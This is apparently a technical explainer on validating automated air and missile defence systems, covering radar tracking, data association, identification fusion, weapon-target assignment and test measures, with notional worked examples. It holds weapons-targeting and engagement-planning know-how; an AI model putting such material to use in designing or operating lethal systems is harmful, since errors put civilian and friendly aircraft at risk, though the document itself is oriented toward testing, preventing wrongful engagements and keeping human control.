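# Validating automated defences against many simultaneous fast-moving threats

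## What these systems do and what it means to validate them

Air and missile defence means finding hostile aircraft, missiles, rockets or drones in flight and stopping them before they reach their targets. For most of its history, a person decided when to fire. Some modern defences leave much of that decision to software because many threats can arrive at once, there are only a few seconds to a few minutes to decide, and the threats compete for the same sensors, operators and stock of countermeasures. Countermeasures include interceptor missiles, guns, jammers and decoys. A raid is a group of threats that arrive close enough together to compete for these resources.

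That competition is a large reason these systems are hard to test. A defence that can stop each kind of threat on its own may still miss one when several arrive together, and a single leaker (a threat that gets through) can cripple a ship. Validating such a defence means establishing, before anyone needs it, that it stops raids, spares friendly and civilian aircraft, and stays under human control.

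The US Navy's Ship Self-Defense System combines radars, decoys, short-range missiles and a rapid-fire gun into one automated defence against anti-ship missiles. Prengaman, Wetzlar and Bailey (2001) describe its design and testing in unusual detail in *Integrated Ship Defense*, though they were engineers at the Johns Hopkins laboratory that helped to build it. The US Army's land-based Patriot fires interceptors at aircraft and at short- and medium-range ballistic missiles. Iran launched a salvo at Al Udeid Air Base in Qatar during its 12-day war with Israel in 2025. *Missile Defense System (MDS)*, by the Pentagon's Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E), says Patriot showed "some capability" against that raid. DOT&E is an independent test office that reports to the defence secretary and to Congress.

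Counter-drone defence can reuse older equipment. The U.S. Navy fits its ships with Phalanx, a radar-guided gun, as a last layer of defence against missiles. An added electro-optical sensor lets it also engage small boats, helicopters and drones. According to NAVSEA, the Navy's engineering command, a land version defends against rockets, artillery shells and mortar rounds.

### One engagement, then ten

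An engagement is the use of one countermeasure against one object. When a single missile skims the sea towards a ship, the ship's search radar picks up a return as its antenna sweeps past. Waves and jamming produce returns too, so the software waits for more and joins them into a track, which is its running estimate of one object's position, velocity and identity. Identity is harder to establish. Friendly aircraft can answer a coded radio challenge known as identification friend or foe (IFF), but an object that does not reply is not necessarily hostile.

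The software then works out whether the object is closing on the ship and when it would arrive. It compares the track with preset engagement rules that determine which tracks the system may engage and whether a person must approve. If the track qualifies, the software picks a countermeasure and when to use it. After the interceptor flies out, sensors check whether the threat has gone. If it has not, the system chooses a weapon again, with less time left.

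The Ship Self-Defense System has an extra step midway through the sequence, in which its software can point a fire-control radar at an object the search radar has found. The fire-control radar measures far more often, which helps against a fast missile because a search radar that takes several seconds to rotate may build its track too slowly. Phalanx does the whole sequence, from search to checking the result, within one mount.

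The steps are the same for ten threats, but the steps for one threat interfere with those for the others. If a ship has two fire-control radars, for example, they must switch among the ten tracks. An interceptor already flying towards one missile cannot be used against another, and two weapons may go to the same missile while another gets none. Debris from an early intercept clutters the sensor picture for later ones. The final check is also harder, because the system must determine which of the ten objects is gone.

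Time is the tightest constraint. Prengaman and colleagues give a simple calculation for a supersonic sea-skimming missile. The curve of the Earth hides it until it is about 10 nautical miles away; at half a nautical mile per second it arrives 20 seconds later. They put a typical manual decision at 15 seconds, which leaves five for everything else. Slower threats allow more, so consider a gentler, entirely notional budget:

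| Step | Notional seconds |
|---|---|
| First detection to impact | 90 |
| Building a firm track and identifying it | −10 |
| Flight of the first interceptor | −20 |
| Checking the result | −5 |
| Flight of a second interceptor, if the first misses | −20 |
| Safety margin before impact | −10 |
| Left for a person to decide | 25 |

For one threat, 25 seconds is tolerable. If ten appear at once and one person reviews them in turn, each gets 2.5 seconds, which is barely enough time to read the label on a track. Giving up the second shot frees another 25 seconds and doubles the time per threat to five seconds, but leaves no remedy for a miss. More reviewers would help, but less than it might seem, because the interceptors are shared and approving one engagement affects what remains for the others.

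One answer is to move people from approving every engagement (human in the loop) to supervising a system that engages by itself and stopping it when necessary (human on the loop). Planners of Golden Dome, the proposed US homeland missile shield, are considering this approach. Defense One's *New Golden Dome details emerge from industry day* (2025) quotes Dan Wald of the contractor Booz Allen Hamilton, who expected AI to cut the people needed for fire control from a dozen to two. No test result supports that expectation yet, and a supervisor with 2.5 seconds per threat is as short of time as an approver.

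### Two opposite errors

The system can fail to stop a real threat, or it can fire when it should not. Firing at a friendly, neutral or civilian object is a wrongful engagement. Prengaman and colleagues add the case where the system fires at nothing, because the software has built a track out of clutter, jamming or a duplicate of another track. This may hurt nobody, but it wastes an interceptor, and they warn that commanders who see it happen may stop using the automatic mode.

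The more damage an action can do, the less error is acceptable. The laboratory's tolerances for the Ship Self-Defense System allow one false first alert to the operators every 24 hours. They allow one false recommendation to fire every *x* hours (*x* is classified), one false automatic gun engagement every 10*x* hours, and one false automatic missile launch every 100*x* hours. So the software needs much stronger evidence to launch a missile than to recommend launching one.

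Because evidence takes time to collect, reducing one of the two errors raises the risk of the other. Officers on these ships can choose a "Normal" or a "Sensitive" response. On "Sensitive", the system acts on a weaker track, which lets it fire earlier at a real missile but slightly raises the chance that it fires at a false one. In the notional budget above, halving the ten seconds for tracking and identification gives the defence five more seconds, but every later decision is then based on about half as many radar looks.

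Track quality, however, shows only whether an object is real. An airliner also produces an excellent track, so sparing it depends on identification, which involves the same trade-off. A rule to engage only what the sensors have positively identified as hostile spares a civilian aircraft with a broken radio, but it also lets through a missile that isn't identified in time. A rule to engage anything fast, inbound and silent would target both. Better sensors or more distinctive IFF can reduce both errors, but changing the settings on the same equipment mostly reduces one by increasing the other. A test that counts only intercepts can therefore make a dangerous setting look like an improvement.

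People make the same error without automation. In March 2026, during an Iranian attack with aircraft, missiles and drones, Kuwaiti air defences mistakenly shot down three American F-15E fighters, according to a US Central Command statement reported by Michigan Public (2026). Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Aircraft Suspected of Shooting Down US F-15s* points to at least one Kuwaiti fighter as the likely cause. The case therefore illustrates how hard it is to identify aircraft in a mixed attack, but it isn't evidence about automated systems.

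### What the testing words mean

Verification checks whether software, or a model, matches its specification, while validation checks whether it serves its real purpose. For example, a specification might require an engagement order within two seconds of a firm track. Software that does this every time passes verification. But if it raises so many false alarms near a busy coast that a ship's crew switches off the automatic mode, it fails validation as a defence of that ship. More testing against the two-second requirement would not reveal the problem.

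Both words also apply to simulations, which most of the official definitions concern. The US Department of Defense (DoD, 2024) defines validation of a model as determining how accurately it represents the real world "from the perspective of the specific intended use". Testers do this by comparing the model with referent data, meaning real-world measurements of the thing modelled. Accreditation is the later decision by an authorised official or organisation to certify the model as acceptable for a stated purpose.

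The stated purpose affects what testers must validate. For models that support operational tests, DoD's *Modeling and Simulation Verification, Validation, and Accreditation for Operational Test and Evaluation* (2024) requires verification and validation to be complete for the relevant region of the operational envelope before accreditation. The envelope is the range of threats, environments, equipment states and crew conditions in which the system is meant to work. Under that rule, a simulation that testers have validated only for two missiles over open ocean cannot be accredited for ten missiles near a coast.

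Testing of the system itself divides in a similar way. GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2025), a review by the US Congress's audit agency, describes developmental testing as work by contractors and government to get feedback on a design before production or deployment. Much of this testing checks whether the system meets its specification. Operational testing checks whether the system works in realistic conditions with the people who will use it. US law, as published on govinfo, requires a field test "under realistic combat conditions" to judge a weapon's fitness for use "by typical military users", which excludes an engineer who wrote the tracking software. DoD's *Operational Test and Evaluation and Live Fire Test and Evaluation* (2024) adds that both the equipment and the surrounding systems must represent what the forces will have in service.

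GAO's *Navy Shipbuilding* (2026) reports that, according to Navy test officials, their older practice amounted to working through a checklist of specifications from years earlier, so a weapon could pass developmental testing without meeting the fleet's needs. The Navy now tries to combine developmental and operational testing earlier, when faults are still cheap to fix, an approach it calls integrated testing.

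### Why nobody can rehearse the whole task

For safety reasons, a raid defence mostly cannot be validated by repeatedly firing realistic raids at a ship with an ordinary crew aboard. The Navy used a crewed ship for its 1997 operational evaluation of the Ship Self-Defense System, so it could fire only subsonic targets. Supersonic targets had to be left for a later trial on a remotely controlled test ship with nobody on board. Neither trial therefore covered the full task of defending a crewed ship against realistic threats.

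The Navy's current test ship is a destroyer with nearly 50 years of service. GAO's auditors learned that low-pressure cleaning had blown a hole in one of its tanks, and they found no settled plan to replace its testing capability. Navy acquisition officials told the auditors that they had no requirement for such a ship after fiscal year 2029. The operational testers disagreed, arguing that close-range firings at crewed ships remain too dangerous and that simulations still need the live data. The testers' case is stronger, since the Navy lacks a requirement partly because future programmes have not yet reached the stage of writing one.

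The main measure of success is the probability of raid annihilation, the chance that the defence defeats every threat in a raid. Prengaman and colleagues state that missiles and expendable targets cost too much to measure this probability precisely by live firing. Targets that behave like the real threat are also scarce. GAO found a test plan whose listed limitations included a target the Navy had never developed. Ships' other duties can delay testing too. The operational test period of the carrier *Gerald R. Ford* began in August 2022, and testing may not finish until fiscal year 2027 because of the ship's deployments. Testers also cannot produce weather conditions on demand, such as the atmospheric layer that traps radar energy near the sea and fills a display with distant echoes.

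Testers could not buy future threats even with a generous budget. In 2001 Prengaman and colleagues counted roughly 100 variants of anti-ship missile in service, in development or in prospect. DOT&E has reported every year since fiscal year 2021 that adversaries develop threats faster than the Pentagon develops targets and threat models to represent them. In its latest assessment, it lists raid size among the things that missile-defence tests and simulations have covered too narrowly.

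The defence also keeps changing. The US Missile Defense Agency has been updating the software of THAAD, a longer-range companion to Patriot, in response to recent combat, and DOT&E cautions that these updates still need their own operational testing. A change to the tracking code can make last year's test firings irrelevant, so DoD requires testers to review whether later hardware or software changes have affected data they had already accepted.

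War provides full-scale events, and the Missile Defense Agency's analysis of them has led to software improvements and new test ideas. But battles are not designed as experiments, and evaluators do not always get the evidence. For example, DOT&E has no access to the Army's data on Patriot's performance in Ukraine.

### The order of the work

No single trial can show whether such a system works, so testers combine evidence from several partial ones. They first define what counts as success and how much error of each kind is tolerable, because the number of trials they need depends on both. They then run live trials, both for the results and to supply referent data for simulation. Once they have shown that a simulation can be trusted for a stated range of conditions, they can use it to run raids that cannot be staged live, and then to search deliberately for failures. They also test whether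 real crews can understand and stop the system in the seconds available. All these steps come before an official decides whether to allow the system's use, where, and in which mode.

Real programmes overlap and repeat these stages. DoD describes the link between live trials and simulation as a loop of "predict, live test, refine". Programmes also take stages out of order. For example, the first ship with the Ship Self-Defense System deployed in October 1997, before the supersonic trials on the uncrewed test ship in 1998 and 1999.

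## How sensor data becomes a decision to engage

The steps between a radar return and an interceptor launch use old, mostly public methods. Many are also used in robots and air traffic control, so engineers know their typical failures even when a particular weapon's code is secret. The numbers in the examples are hypothetical unless they come from a named paper.

### Following one object

A search radar measures an object's position, with some error, each time its beam sweeps past. The standard way to turn those measurements into a track is the Kalman filter, which estimates the object's position and velocity and the uncertainty of each. The filter repeatedly predicts where the object will be at the next sweep, then corrects the prediction when the measurement arrives.

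Suppose a missile is 10,000 metres away and closing at 300 metres per second, and the radar measures its position every two seconds. The filter predicts that the missile will be 9,400 metres away at the next measurement. This prediction is less certain than the current estimate because any error in velocity adds to the uncertainty in position over those two seconds. If the current estimate has a typical error (standard deviation) of 40 metres in position and 15 metres per second in velocity, the velocity error contributes 30 metres. When the two errors are independent, their squares add, so the prediction has a typical error of 50 metres (40² + 30² = 50²).

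The radar then reports 9,300 metres, which is 100 metres closer than predicted. The filter moves its estimate part of the way towards the measurement. The fraction it moves is the Kalman gain:

$$K = \frac{\sigma_p^2}{\sigma_p^2 + \sigma_m^2}$$

Here $\sigma_p$ is the typical error of the prediction and $\sigma_m$ that of the measurement. If the radar's error is also 50 metres, the gain is one half and the new estimate is 9,350 metres. Its typical error is about 35 metres, smaller than that of the prediction or the measurement alone. With a radar error of 25 metres, the gain would be 0.8 and the estimate 9,320 metres. The filter also uses the 100-metre difference between prediction and measurement to correct the velocity, which this radar does not measure. An object that is closer than expected has probably been flying faster, so in the 50-metre case the filter raises the closing speed from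 300 to 309 metres per second.

*Principles of Robot Autonomy*, a Stanford textbook (Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues, 2026), gives the general version in matrices and the conditions under which the filter has the smallest mean squared error: the motion and measurements must follow linear equations, and the noise must follow a bell curve. A real object breaks these conditions whenever it turns. Engineers allow for turns by adding extra uncertainty, called process noise, to every prediction, which raises the gain. With too little process noise, the track lags. An aircraft that accelerates sideways at 3 g for two seconds ends up about 60 metres from where a constant-velocity prediction puts it. Too much process noise makes both the track and the predicted intercept point jitter with every noisy measurement.

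Validators need to test both the tracker's estimate and its reported uncertainty, since the later steps use both. They can fly a target that records its own true position, then divide the tracker's actual error in each coordinate at each look by the standard deviation it reported. The squares of those ratios should average about one. An average of four means the actual errors are twice as large as reported. Turns, missed looks and long ranges each need their own average, because hours of straight flight can hide a few seconds when the reported uncertainty is far too small.

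### Matching detections to tracks

With several objects in view, the software has to decide which detection belongs to which track before it can correct its predictions, a step called data association. It usually starts by setting a gate, a region around each track's predicted position, and ignoring detections outside that region for that track. In the missile example, the prediction and radar errors have a combined standard deviation of about 71 metres, so a gate of three standard deviations extends 212 metres in either direction.

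The simplest method gives each track its nearest detection, but the result can depend on which pair the software fixes first. Suppose it expects two objects at 0 and 100 metres along a line, with gates of 150 metres, and the radar reports detections at 60 and 170. The closest pair is the second track and the detection at 60. If the software fixes that pair first, the only detection left for the first track is 170 metres away, outside its gate. That detection may then start a new track for an object that already has one. Matching 0 with 60 and 100 with 170 avoids this. *Distributed Kalman–Consensus Filtering with Adaptive Uncertainty Weighting for Multi-Object Tracking* (2026), which concerns teams of mobile robots, uses "global" nearest neighbour, which considers all the pairs together. The software scales each distance by its uncertainty, then uses the Hungarian algorithm, a fast exact method,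 to find the set of pairs with the smallest total scaled distance.

Global nearest neighbour still fixes one matching of detections to tracks at every look. Two older methods avoid this. Joint probabilistic data association updates each track with an average of all the detections in its gate, weighted by the probability that each belongs to the track. Multiple-hypothesis tracking keeps several complete matching histories and selects one after more looks.

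| Method | What it does with an ambiguous look | Typical fault when objects are close |
|---|---|---|
| Global nearest neighbour | Commits to the matching with the smallest total distance | Tracks swap or drift apart |
| Joint probabilistic | Averages over the plausible detections | Tracks merge |
| Multiple-hypothesis | Keeps several histories and decides later | Tracks drift apart or swap |

Both alternatives need more computing. If detections can be missed or false, there are seven ways to match two tracks with two detections, 130,922 for seven and seven, and about 235 million for ten and ten. *Track Coalescence and Repulsion* (2021) puts the limit for summing over every joint matching at about seven targets. Working trackers avoid this limit on the exact sum by using gates and approximations. In multiple-hypothesis tracking, the number of histories also grows exponentially with time,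 so practical versions discard unlikely ones and make a firm decision about each look once it is a few steps old.

Kropfreiter, Meyer and colleagues (2023), in a longer paper also titled *Track Coalescence and Repulsion*, explain the faults in the last column. Under the probabilistic method, two tracks with identical predictions get identical updates, so measurements cannot separate them once they have fully merged. Firm decisions push tracks apart. Suppose two objects on a line are closer together than the radar's error, and a rule always assigns the higher measurement to the higher object. Noise sometimes reverses the order of the measurements, and the rule then counts the reversal as positive distance, so the objects appear too far apart on average. The paper's formula implies that objects one standard deviation apart appear 1.4 apart on average, while at three standard deviations the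 effect has almost gone. When the objects' paths cross, the estimated tracks tend to "bounce" off each other. The paper favours belief propagation, a newer method that approximates the probabilistic average efficiently. In four simulated scenarios it reduced the merging and showed no repulsion, though simulated targets are easier to track than real ones near a cluttered coast.

A missile crossing the path of an airliner can produce any of three faults:

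- Swapped tracks: the missile's track follows the airliner away from the crossing, and the airliner's track follows the missile.
- A lost track: while the two are close together, the radar may see only one return. One track takes it and the other continues on predictions alone, growing less certain at each look until the software deletes it.
- A duplicate track: an object turns during the confusion and reappears outside its gate. The software starts a new track for it while the old one is still coasting.

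Tests can easily miss a swap between two tracks because both still follow real objects, so a score that compares each track with the nearest true position will look excellent. Testers have to record which object was which throughout, and count swaps, losses and duplicates separately from position error. Crossings at shallow angles warrant extra runs because the objects spend longer inside each other's gates.

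### Working out what the object is

Identification combines evidence of uneven quality. A valid IFF reply is strong evidence that an aircraft is friendly. A missing reply is weaker evidence that it is hostile, because transponders break and codes expire. Speed, height and heading help, but an airliner descending towards a coastal airport can look like an attacker. Flight plans show which civil aircraft to expect. Other ships and aircraft share tracks, often with an identity attached.

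The software must distinguish an aircraft that did not reply to an IFF interrogation from one that was never interrogated. The *asterix specification*, which defines a message format for sharing surveillance tracks, has four codes for one encrypted IFF mode: no interrogation, friendly, unknown and no reply. "No interrogation" gives no information about the aircraft, so a program that treats it as "no reply" is using evidence that doesn't exist. The format also marks tracks that match a flight plan, and aircraft whose broadcast position disagrees with other sensors.

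According to *Bayesian Multi-sensor Data Fusion for Target Identification*, the military standard for combining such evidence uses Bayesian decision theory, and naval and ground-based air-defence systems already run it. The software starts with the odds that an object in that area is hostile. For each piece of evidence, it multiplies the odds by the chance of seeing it from a hostile object divided by the chance of seeing it from a civil one. The decision part then weighs the cost of each possible mistake. A notional case with only two possibilities shows the arithmetic:

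| Evidence | Chance if hostile | Chance if civil | Odds afterwards (hostile : civil) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | – | – | 1 : 20 |
| No reply to any IFF or civil interrogation | 0.98 | 0.05 | about 1 : 1 |
| Fast, direct approach | 0.5 | 0.1 | about 5 : 1 |
| Matches a flight plan | 0.02 | 0.8 | about 1 : 8 |

The final odds give an 11% chance that the object is hostile. If the airliner left late and the ship's flight-plan file is an hour old, the aircraft no longer matches the file. The probability of a mismatch is 0.2 for a civil aircraft and 0.98 for a hostile one. The odds that the aircraft is hostile therefore rise to 24 to 1, or 96%, although nothing about it has changed.

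The error can then spread if the ship shares its track with the label "hostile" and a second ship, which has no flight-plan feed, adopts the label. When the second ship reports the track back, the first ship's software may treat the report as independent evidence. If it weights that evidence at five to one, the odds that the track is hostile rise to 120 to 1, or 99%, although no one has observed anything new. Multiplying the odds is valid only when the pieces of evidence are independent, and here the second report is a copy of the first. Refreshing the flight-plan file may not remove the error, because the second ship still has the label.

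The starting odds matter as much as the sensors. Near a busy airport they might be 1 to 200. The missing reply and direct approach would then raise them only to 1 to 2, compared with 5 to 1 over the quieter sea. Software that is well calibrated for one place can therefore be dangerous in another if it keeps the same settings.

Farrell (2022), in *A Transferable Belief Model Approach to Combat Identification*, uses a medical puzzle to object to ordinary Bayesian combination. One doctor thinks a patient's headaches are 99% likely to be migraine and 1% a stroke. Another thinks 99% allergies and 1% a stroke. Combining the two opinions makes a stroke certain, because it is the only diagnosis both doctors allow. The transferable belief model does not rescale the result to 100%, so it assigns the remaining 99.99% to something outside the list. If the three possibilities were an airliner, a business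 jet and a missile, the Bayesian method would be certain the object was a missile, and a defence acting on that result could shoot down a passenger aircraft.

However, the puzzle depends heavily on each doctor giving the other's diagnosis zero probability. If each gave it even a 1% chance, the usual Bayesian arithmetic would put the probability of a stroke at about half a percent. Forbidding zeros is much easier than replacing the whole method, but it does not help with an object whose type is missing from the list, since the software must still divide 100% among the listed types.

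Farrell also shows how a tracking fault becomes an identification fault. Suppose a track with a 95% chance of being hostile crosses one with a 2% chance, and there is a 30% chance that the tracker swapped them. The correct figures are then about 67% and 30%. If the software keeps the old labels, it will still show 95% and 2%, and an officer who doesn't know about the crossing has no reason to doubt them. Farrell would record the possible swap on both tracks until later evidence settles it. Proof that one of the pair is civil then implies that the other is hostile. This inference is useful, but it holds only if exactly two objects were involved and their labels were correct before the crossing. With a third aircraft nearby, an innocent one could look hostile by elimination.

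Testing with clean inputs will find few of these problems. Validators should feed the software late, missing and contradictory inputs, measure how much each one changes the label, and check that the label recovers when the input does. Each piece of evidence needs a timestamp and a record of its origin so that the software can discount old data and repeated reports. The test traffic should include delayed airliners and aircraft with broken transponders at realistic densities. It should also include friendly aircraft, because identification faults contributed to the cruiser USS *Gettysburg* shooting down an American fighter over the Red Sea in December 2024.

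### Dividing countermeasures among threats

The engagement rules remove the tracks that the system may not engage. The software then has to choose which countermeasure to use against which remaining threat. In its basic form, weapon-target assignment means choosing the plan that minimises

$$\sum_{j} V_j \prod_{i} (1-p_{ij})^{x_{ij}}$$

- $j$ runs through the threats and $i$ through the countermeasures.
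- $V_j$ is the value of stopping threat $j$, which might reflect the damage it could do.
- $p_{ij}$ is the probability that countermeasure $i$ stops threat $j$ if the system uses it.
- $x_{ij}$ is 1 if the plan uses countermeasure $i$ against threat $j$, and 0 if it does not. Each countermeasure can go to only one threat.

The product (Π) is the chance that threat $j$ survives everything the plan sends against it. The sum (Σ) adds those chances, each weighted by the value $V_j$. If every $V_j$ is 1, the total is the expected number of threats that get through (leakers).

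Suppose two threats each have a value of 1. Countermeasure A has a 0.9 chance of stopping threat 1 and a 0.8 chance of stopping threat 2. For countermeasure B, the chances are 0.8 and 0.1.

| Plan | Expected leakers | Probability of stopping both |
|---|---|---|
| A on 1, B on 2 | 0.1 + 0.9 = 1.0 | 0.09 |
| A on 2, B on 1 | 0.2 + 0.2 = 0.4 | 0.64 |
| Both on 1 | 0.02 + 1 = 1.02 | 0 |
| Both on 2 | 1 + 0.18 = 1.18 | 0 |

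A program that takes the best single pairing first will assign A to threat 1, because 0.9 is the highest probability available. That leaves B with a threat it is unlikely to stop. Swapping the two assignments slightly lowers the chance of stopping threat 1, but it cuts the expected number of leakers from 1.0 to 0.4 and makes stopping the whole raid about seven times as likely.

The formula assumes that its inputs are correct. It has no term for civilian aircraft, so it treats anything wrongly identified as a threat like any other threat. It also assumes that shots fail independently. If two shots each have an 80% chance of success and their failures are unrelated, the threat has a 4% chance of surviving both. If half the failures come from a bad track that spoils both shots, that chance rises to about 11%, so the formula can make an unsafe plan look safe.

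Ten countermeasures can be assigned to ten threats in ten billion ways, and twenty to twenty in about 10²⁶. Finding the best assignment is hard because the benefit of a second countermeasure depends on what the first has already achieved. When matching detections to tracks, the score of each pair is fixed, so the Hungarian algorithm can find the best matching even when the number of possibilities is enormous.

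Assigning countermeasures to threats can be hard even when there are only two equal threats. If four countermeasures miss either threat with probabilities 0.1, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.4, the best plan assigns the 0.1 and 0.4 countermeasures to one threat and the two 0.2 countermeasures to the other, because the probabilities then multiply to 0.04 for each threat. With a longer list, finding the best plan includes determining whether the probabilities can be split into two groups with equal products, and no known method does this quickly for every list.

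Weapon-target assignment is what mathematicians call NP-complete. A proposed answer is quick to check, but a fast general method for finding one would also solve many other problems for which no fast method is known. Strictly, the term applies to the yes-or-no question of whether some plan leaves no more than a given surviving value. Mammadov, Pearce and colleagues credit the proof to Lloyd and Witsenhausen (1986) in *Distributed Marginal Return* (2026).

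### How good are the fast methods?

NP-completeness concerns the worst cases, and many large cases are manageable. *On Solving Large Scale Dynamic Weapon Target Assignment Problems* (Pytlak, Kisiel and colleagues, 2026) rewrites the problem in terms of patterns. A pattern is a possible set of countermeasures against one threat, with its surviving value calculated in advance. The program picks one pattern per threat so that no countermeasure appears twice. There are too many patterns to list, so the program starts with a few promising ones and adds others only when they could improve the plan.

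Three methods of assigning countermeasures to threats have been compared by score and run time on public sets of test problems. On a desktop computer, the best method took about half a second for 400 threats and 400 countermeasures, and 184 seconds for 10,000 of each. These are abstract problems with known probabilities, so the times don't measure the capacity of a real defence.

The cases where the program performed poorly matter more to a validator than its record results. With 5,000 threats, the program needed 22 seconds for 5,000 countermeasures but 1,169 seconds, over fifty times as long, for 7,500. With five threats and five countermeasures, one method left a surviving value of 87.6 when the best was 43.1, and a better set of starting patterns removed the error. For the largest problems, the paper reports run times but no scores. Because the program uses a rounding shortcut that does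 not guarantee the best plan, the quality of its plans at that scale is unknown.

Mammadov and colleagues study a different setting, where no central computer has all the data. Each platform calculates how much the total would improve if it assigned or moved one of its own weapons. The platforms exchange these figures as bids, accept the best one, discard any other bid that uses the same weapon or affects the same threat, and repeat. The paper proves that the gains of the accepted bids add up exactly, so the platforms can accept many bids at once and communicate less.

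In 100 random problems, this method beat two existing ones, though one of those can send only one weapon to each target, a limitation acknowledged in the paper. The more useful test compares the method with the optimal plan, which could be calculated only for two to five targets. After one or two rounds of messages, the median result was almost identical to the optimum.

A median can hide bad cases, such as the two-threat example above. If the weapons cost nothing, the method assigns weapon A to threat 1 and weapon B to threat 2 in the first round, for a total of 1.0. It stops there because moving either weapon alone would make the total worse (1.02 or 1.18). Switching both weapons' targets at once would bring it down to 0.4, but the method considers only single moves. Communication is another weakness, because each platform waits for bids from all the others before it acts, yet the design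 assumes that no platform has a count of the others. A real system would need a rule for deciding when the last message has arrived, and for carrying on if it never does.

Validators should therefore ask for the largest gap from the optimum as well as the average gap, and include small problems designed to make the method perform badly. They should compare the slowest run times with the time available, and confirm that the program always has a legal plan ready when time runs out. They should also test the probabilities. In the two-threat example, the best plan stays best until B's chance against threat 1 falls to 0.2, so moderate errors in that estimate are harmless. When two plans are nearly tied, a small error can change the choice, but the chosen plan will be only slightly worse.

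### Decisions that unfold over time

The best firing plan depends on whether there is time to check the result of one shot before firing another. Suppose a defence has two interceptors, each with a 0.8 chance of stopping a single threat. Firing both at once leaves a 4% chance that the threat gets through. Firing one, checking, and firing the second only if needed leaves the same 4% chance but uses 1.2 interceptors on average, so there is usually one left for another threat. This approach takes longer and relies on an accurate check. If the sensors mistake one miss in ten for a hit, the chance that the threat gets through rises to 5.6%.

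Ideally, each decision to fire would account for everything that might happen later. Dynamic programming does this by working out the best decision for every possible future situation. But each threat may or may not have survived, so thirty threats give over a billion combinations, even before counting the interceptors left. Some researchers train neural networks to approximate the future consequences of each decision. Pytlak and colleagues instead use a receding horizon, in which the program plans all the remaining intervals, carries out only the plan for the first, observes which threats survived, and plans again.

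The test covered three intervals, with 200 random outcomes for each case. With 400 threats and 400 countermeasures, replanning roughly halved the surviving value compared with a single assignment, but the average number of surviving threats stayed at about 40. The program had become better at choosing which threats to stop, which would be of little help to a ship that has to stop all of them.

The tests also leave out much of what makes a raid dynamic. No new threats appear after the first interval, and the program receives error-free reports of which threats it has destroyed. The paper gives the random arrival of new targets as the reason for studying the problem, but it leaves the fully random version unsolved. A validator would need to add late arrivals and mistaken kill reports, and check whether replanning makes the system switch targets so often that it loses firing time.

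### Faults between the components

A tracker, an identification program and an assignment program can each pass their own tests and still fail together. If the tracker in the two-threat example creates a duplicate of threat 1, the assignment program receives a list of three threats, each of value 1. The best plan for that list sends A to threat 1 and B to its duplicate, for an expected 1.3 leakers out of three. In reality, both countermeasures go to the same missile and nothing engages threat 2, so the expected number of leakers is 1.02, compared with 0.4 under the right plan. The error is in the list, so a better assignment program would choose the same plan. The distributed method is vulnerable to the same error, because it assumes that all platforms already share one list of targets.

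Timing can create the duplicate. The components of an autonomous system run at different speeds, and each uses the latest data available. In the drone that Gammelli and colleagues describe, the object detector runs about 30 times a second, the route planner 10 times and the map only twice, so a component that reads the map may be using data half a second old. A missile covering half a nautical mile per second moves about 460 metres in that time, which would put a detection well outside the 212-metre gate in the earlier example. If a second ship's report arrives half a second late and the software treats it as current, one missile can become two tracks, even if both radars are accurate and both trackers work correctly.

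A change in track number can cause a less obvious fault. Suppose an officer orders the system not to engage track 27, which is an airliner. The tracker loses the airliner in clutter and picks it up again as track 31. If the order is attached only to the track number, it no longer protects the airliner. A change in number can also make the system launch a second interceptor at a missile, because the first is still assigned to the missile's old number.

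To find such faults, testers have to run the whole chain and introduce errors at the start, such as a late report, a crossing, a dropped track or an old flight-plan file. Then they need to compare the final engagement orders with the real objects. Comparing the orders with the tracks would miss both the duplicate and the airliner, because in both cases every order matches the tracks.

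## Choosing the measures and working out how much testing is enough

No test can show that a system has met the order "Defend this airfield". A testable requirement specifies the threats, the conditions, the crew and the state of the equipment, then sets a required level of performance and the confidence with which it must be shown. For example, the defence must stop every missile in at least 90% of ten-missile raids, by day or night, with a trained crew and all equipment working, and testing must show this with 95% confidence.

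Requirements often leave out the conditions in which a defence must work. STAT T&E COE (2012), a US military centre for test statistics, examined a typical requirement for defending a ship against a group of small boats. The requirement gave a probability of stopping each boat before it came within a set distance, which the centre thought "dramatically understates the complexity of this problem". Two teams could test the same ship against this requirement, one in a calm sea and the other in a rough one, and honestly report opposite results.

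### What to measure

| Claim about | Usual measure | What it can hide |
|---|---|---|
| Raid defeat | Share of raids in which nothing gets through (probability of raid annihilation) | One leaker and ten leakers count the same |
| Leakers | Average number per raid | Frequent small failures and a rare disaster can have the same average |
| Wrongful engagements | Orders to engage friendly or civilian objects, per pass or per hour | Zero means little if few such aircraft flew, or if all had working transponders |
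| Track quality | Shares of real objects tracked and correctly identified; duplicate and false tracks | The one missing track may be the missile that hits |
| Decision delay | Time from firm track to engagement order | Quick decisions can be wrong, and an average conceals the slowest |
| Countermeasures spent | Number used per raid | A low count may mean that the system failed to engage |
| Equipment failure | All of the above, with a component switched off | Two components may depend on the same power supply |

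*A Ship Defense Analysis Process* (Farris and Stuckey, 2000) describes how US Navy analysts use several of these measures. They count a raid as defeated if the ship's weapons kill or deceive every target. This is reasonable for one ship, but it doesn't track where a deceived missile goes next. They also count "over-engagements", which are shots at a target that another weapon has already killed. This count helps explain why a defence used many missiles, since poor coordination can waste interceptors even when each weapon works well.

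Testers can measure track quality with formulas from the Pentagon's SIAP System Engineering Task Force. Its *Single Integrated Air Picture (SIAP) Attributes Version 2.0* (2003) treats them as a link between component performance and results such as leakers and friendly fire. Suppose 20 real objects are in the air and the system holds 22 tracks, of which 21 belong to 19 of the objects and one belongs to nothing. Completeness is 19/20, or 95%. Ambiguity is 21/19, or about 1.1 tracks per tracked object, and 1/22 of the tracks (about 5%) are spurious. Other measures cover position error, identity, how often an object's track number changes, and whether different units hold the same picture. Stone Soup's *Track-to-truth metrics* provides several of the formulas as open-source code.

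All these formulas require an accurate record of what was in the sky. The task force warns that in an exercise with uncontrolled commercial traffic, testers can't always tell a spurious track from an airliner nobody had listed. It also weights its averages by the number of objects present, so that hours with two aircraft in view don't outweigh the few minutes of a raid.

Testers need the whole distribution of decision delays, not just the average. If 90 decisions take two seconds and ten take 20, the average is 3.8 seconds, but one threat in ten may arrive before the system acts. Testers also need a rule for counting decisions the system never made. If they leave these out, the system will look faster the more often it fails. Farris and Stuckey's simulation separates the delay before assigning a weapon, the delay before launching it and the delay in checking the result, so an analyst can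 see which takes the most time.

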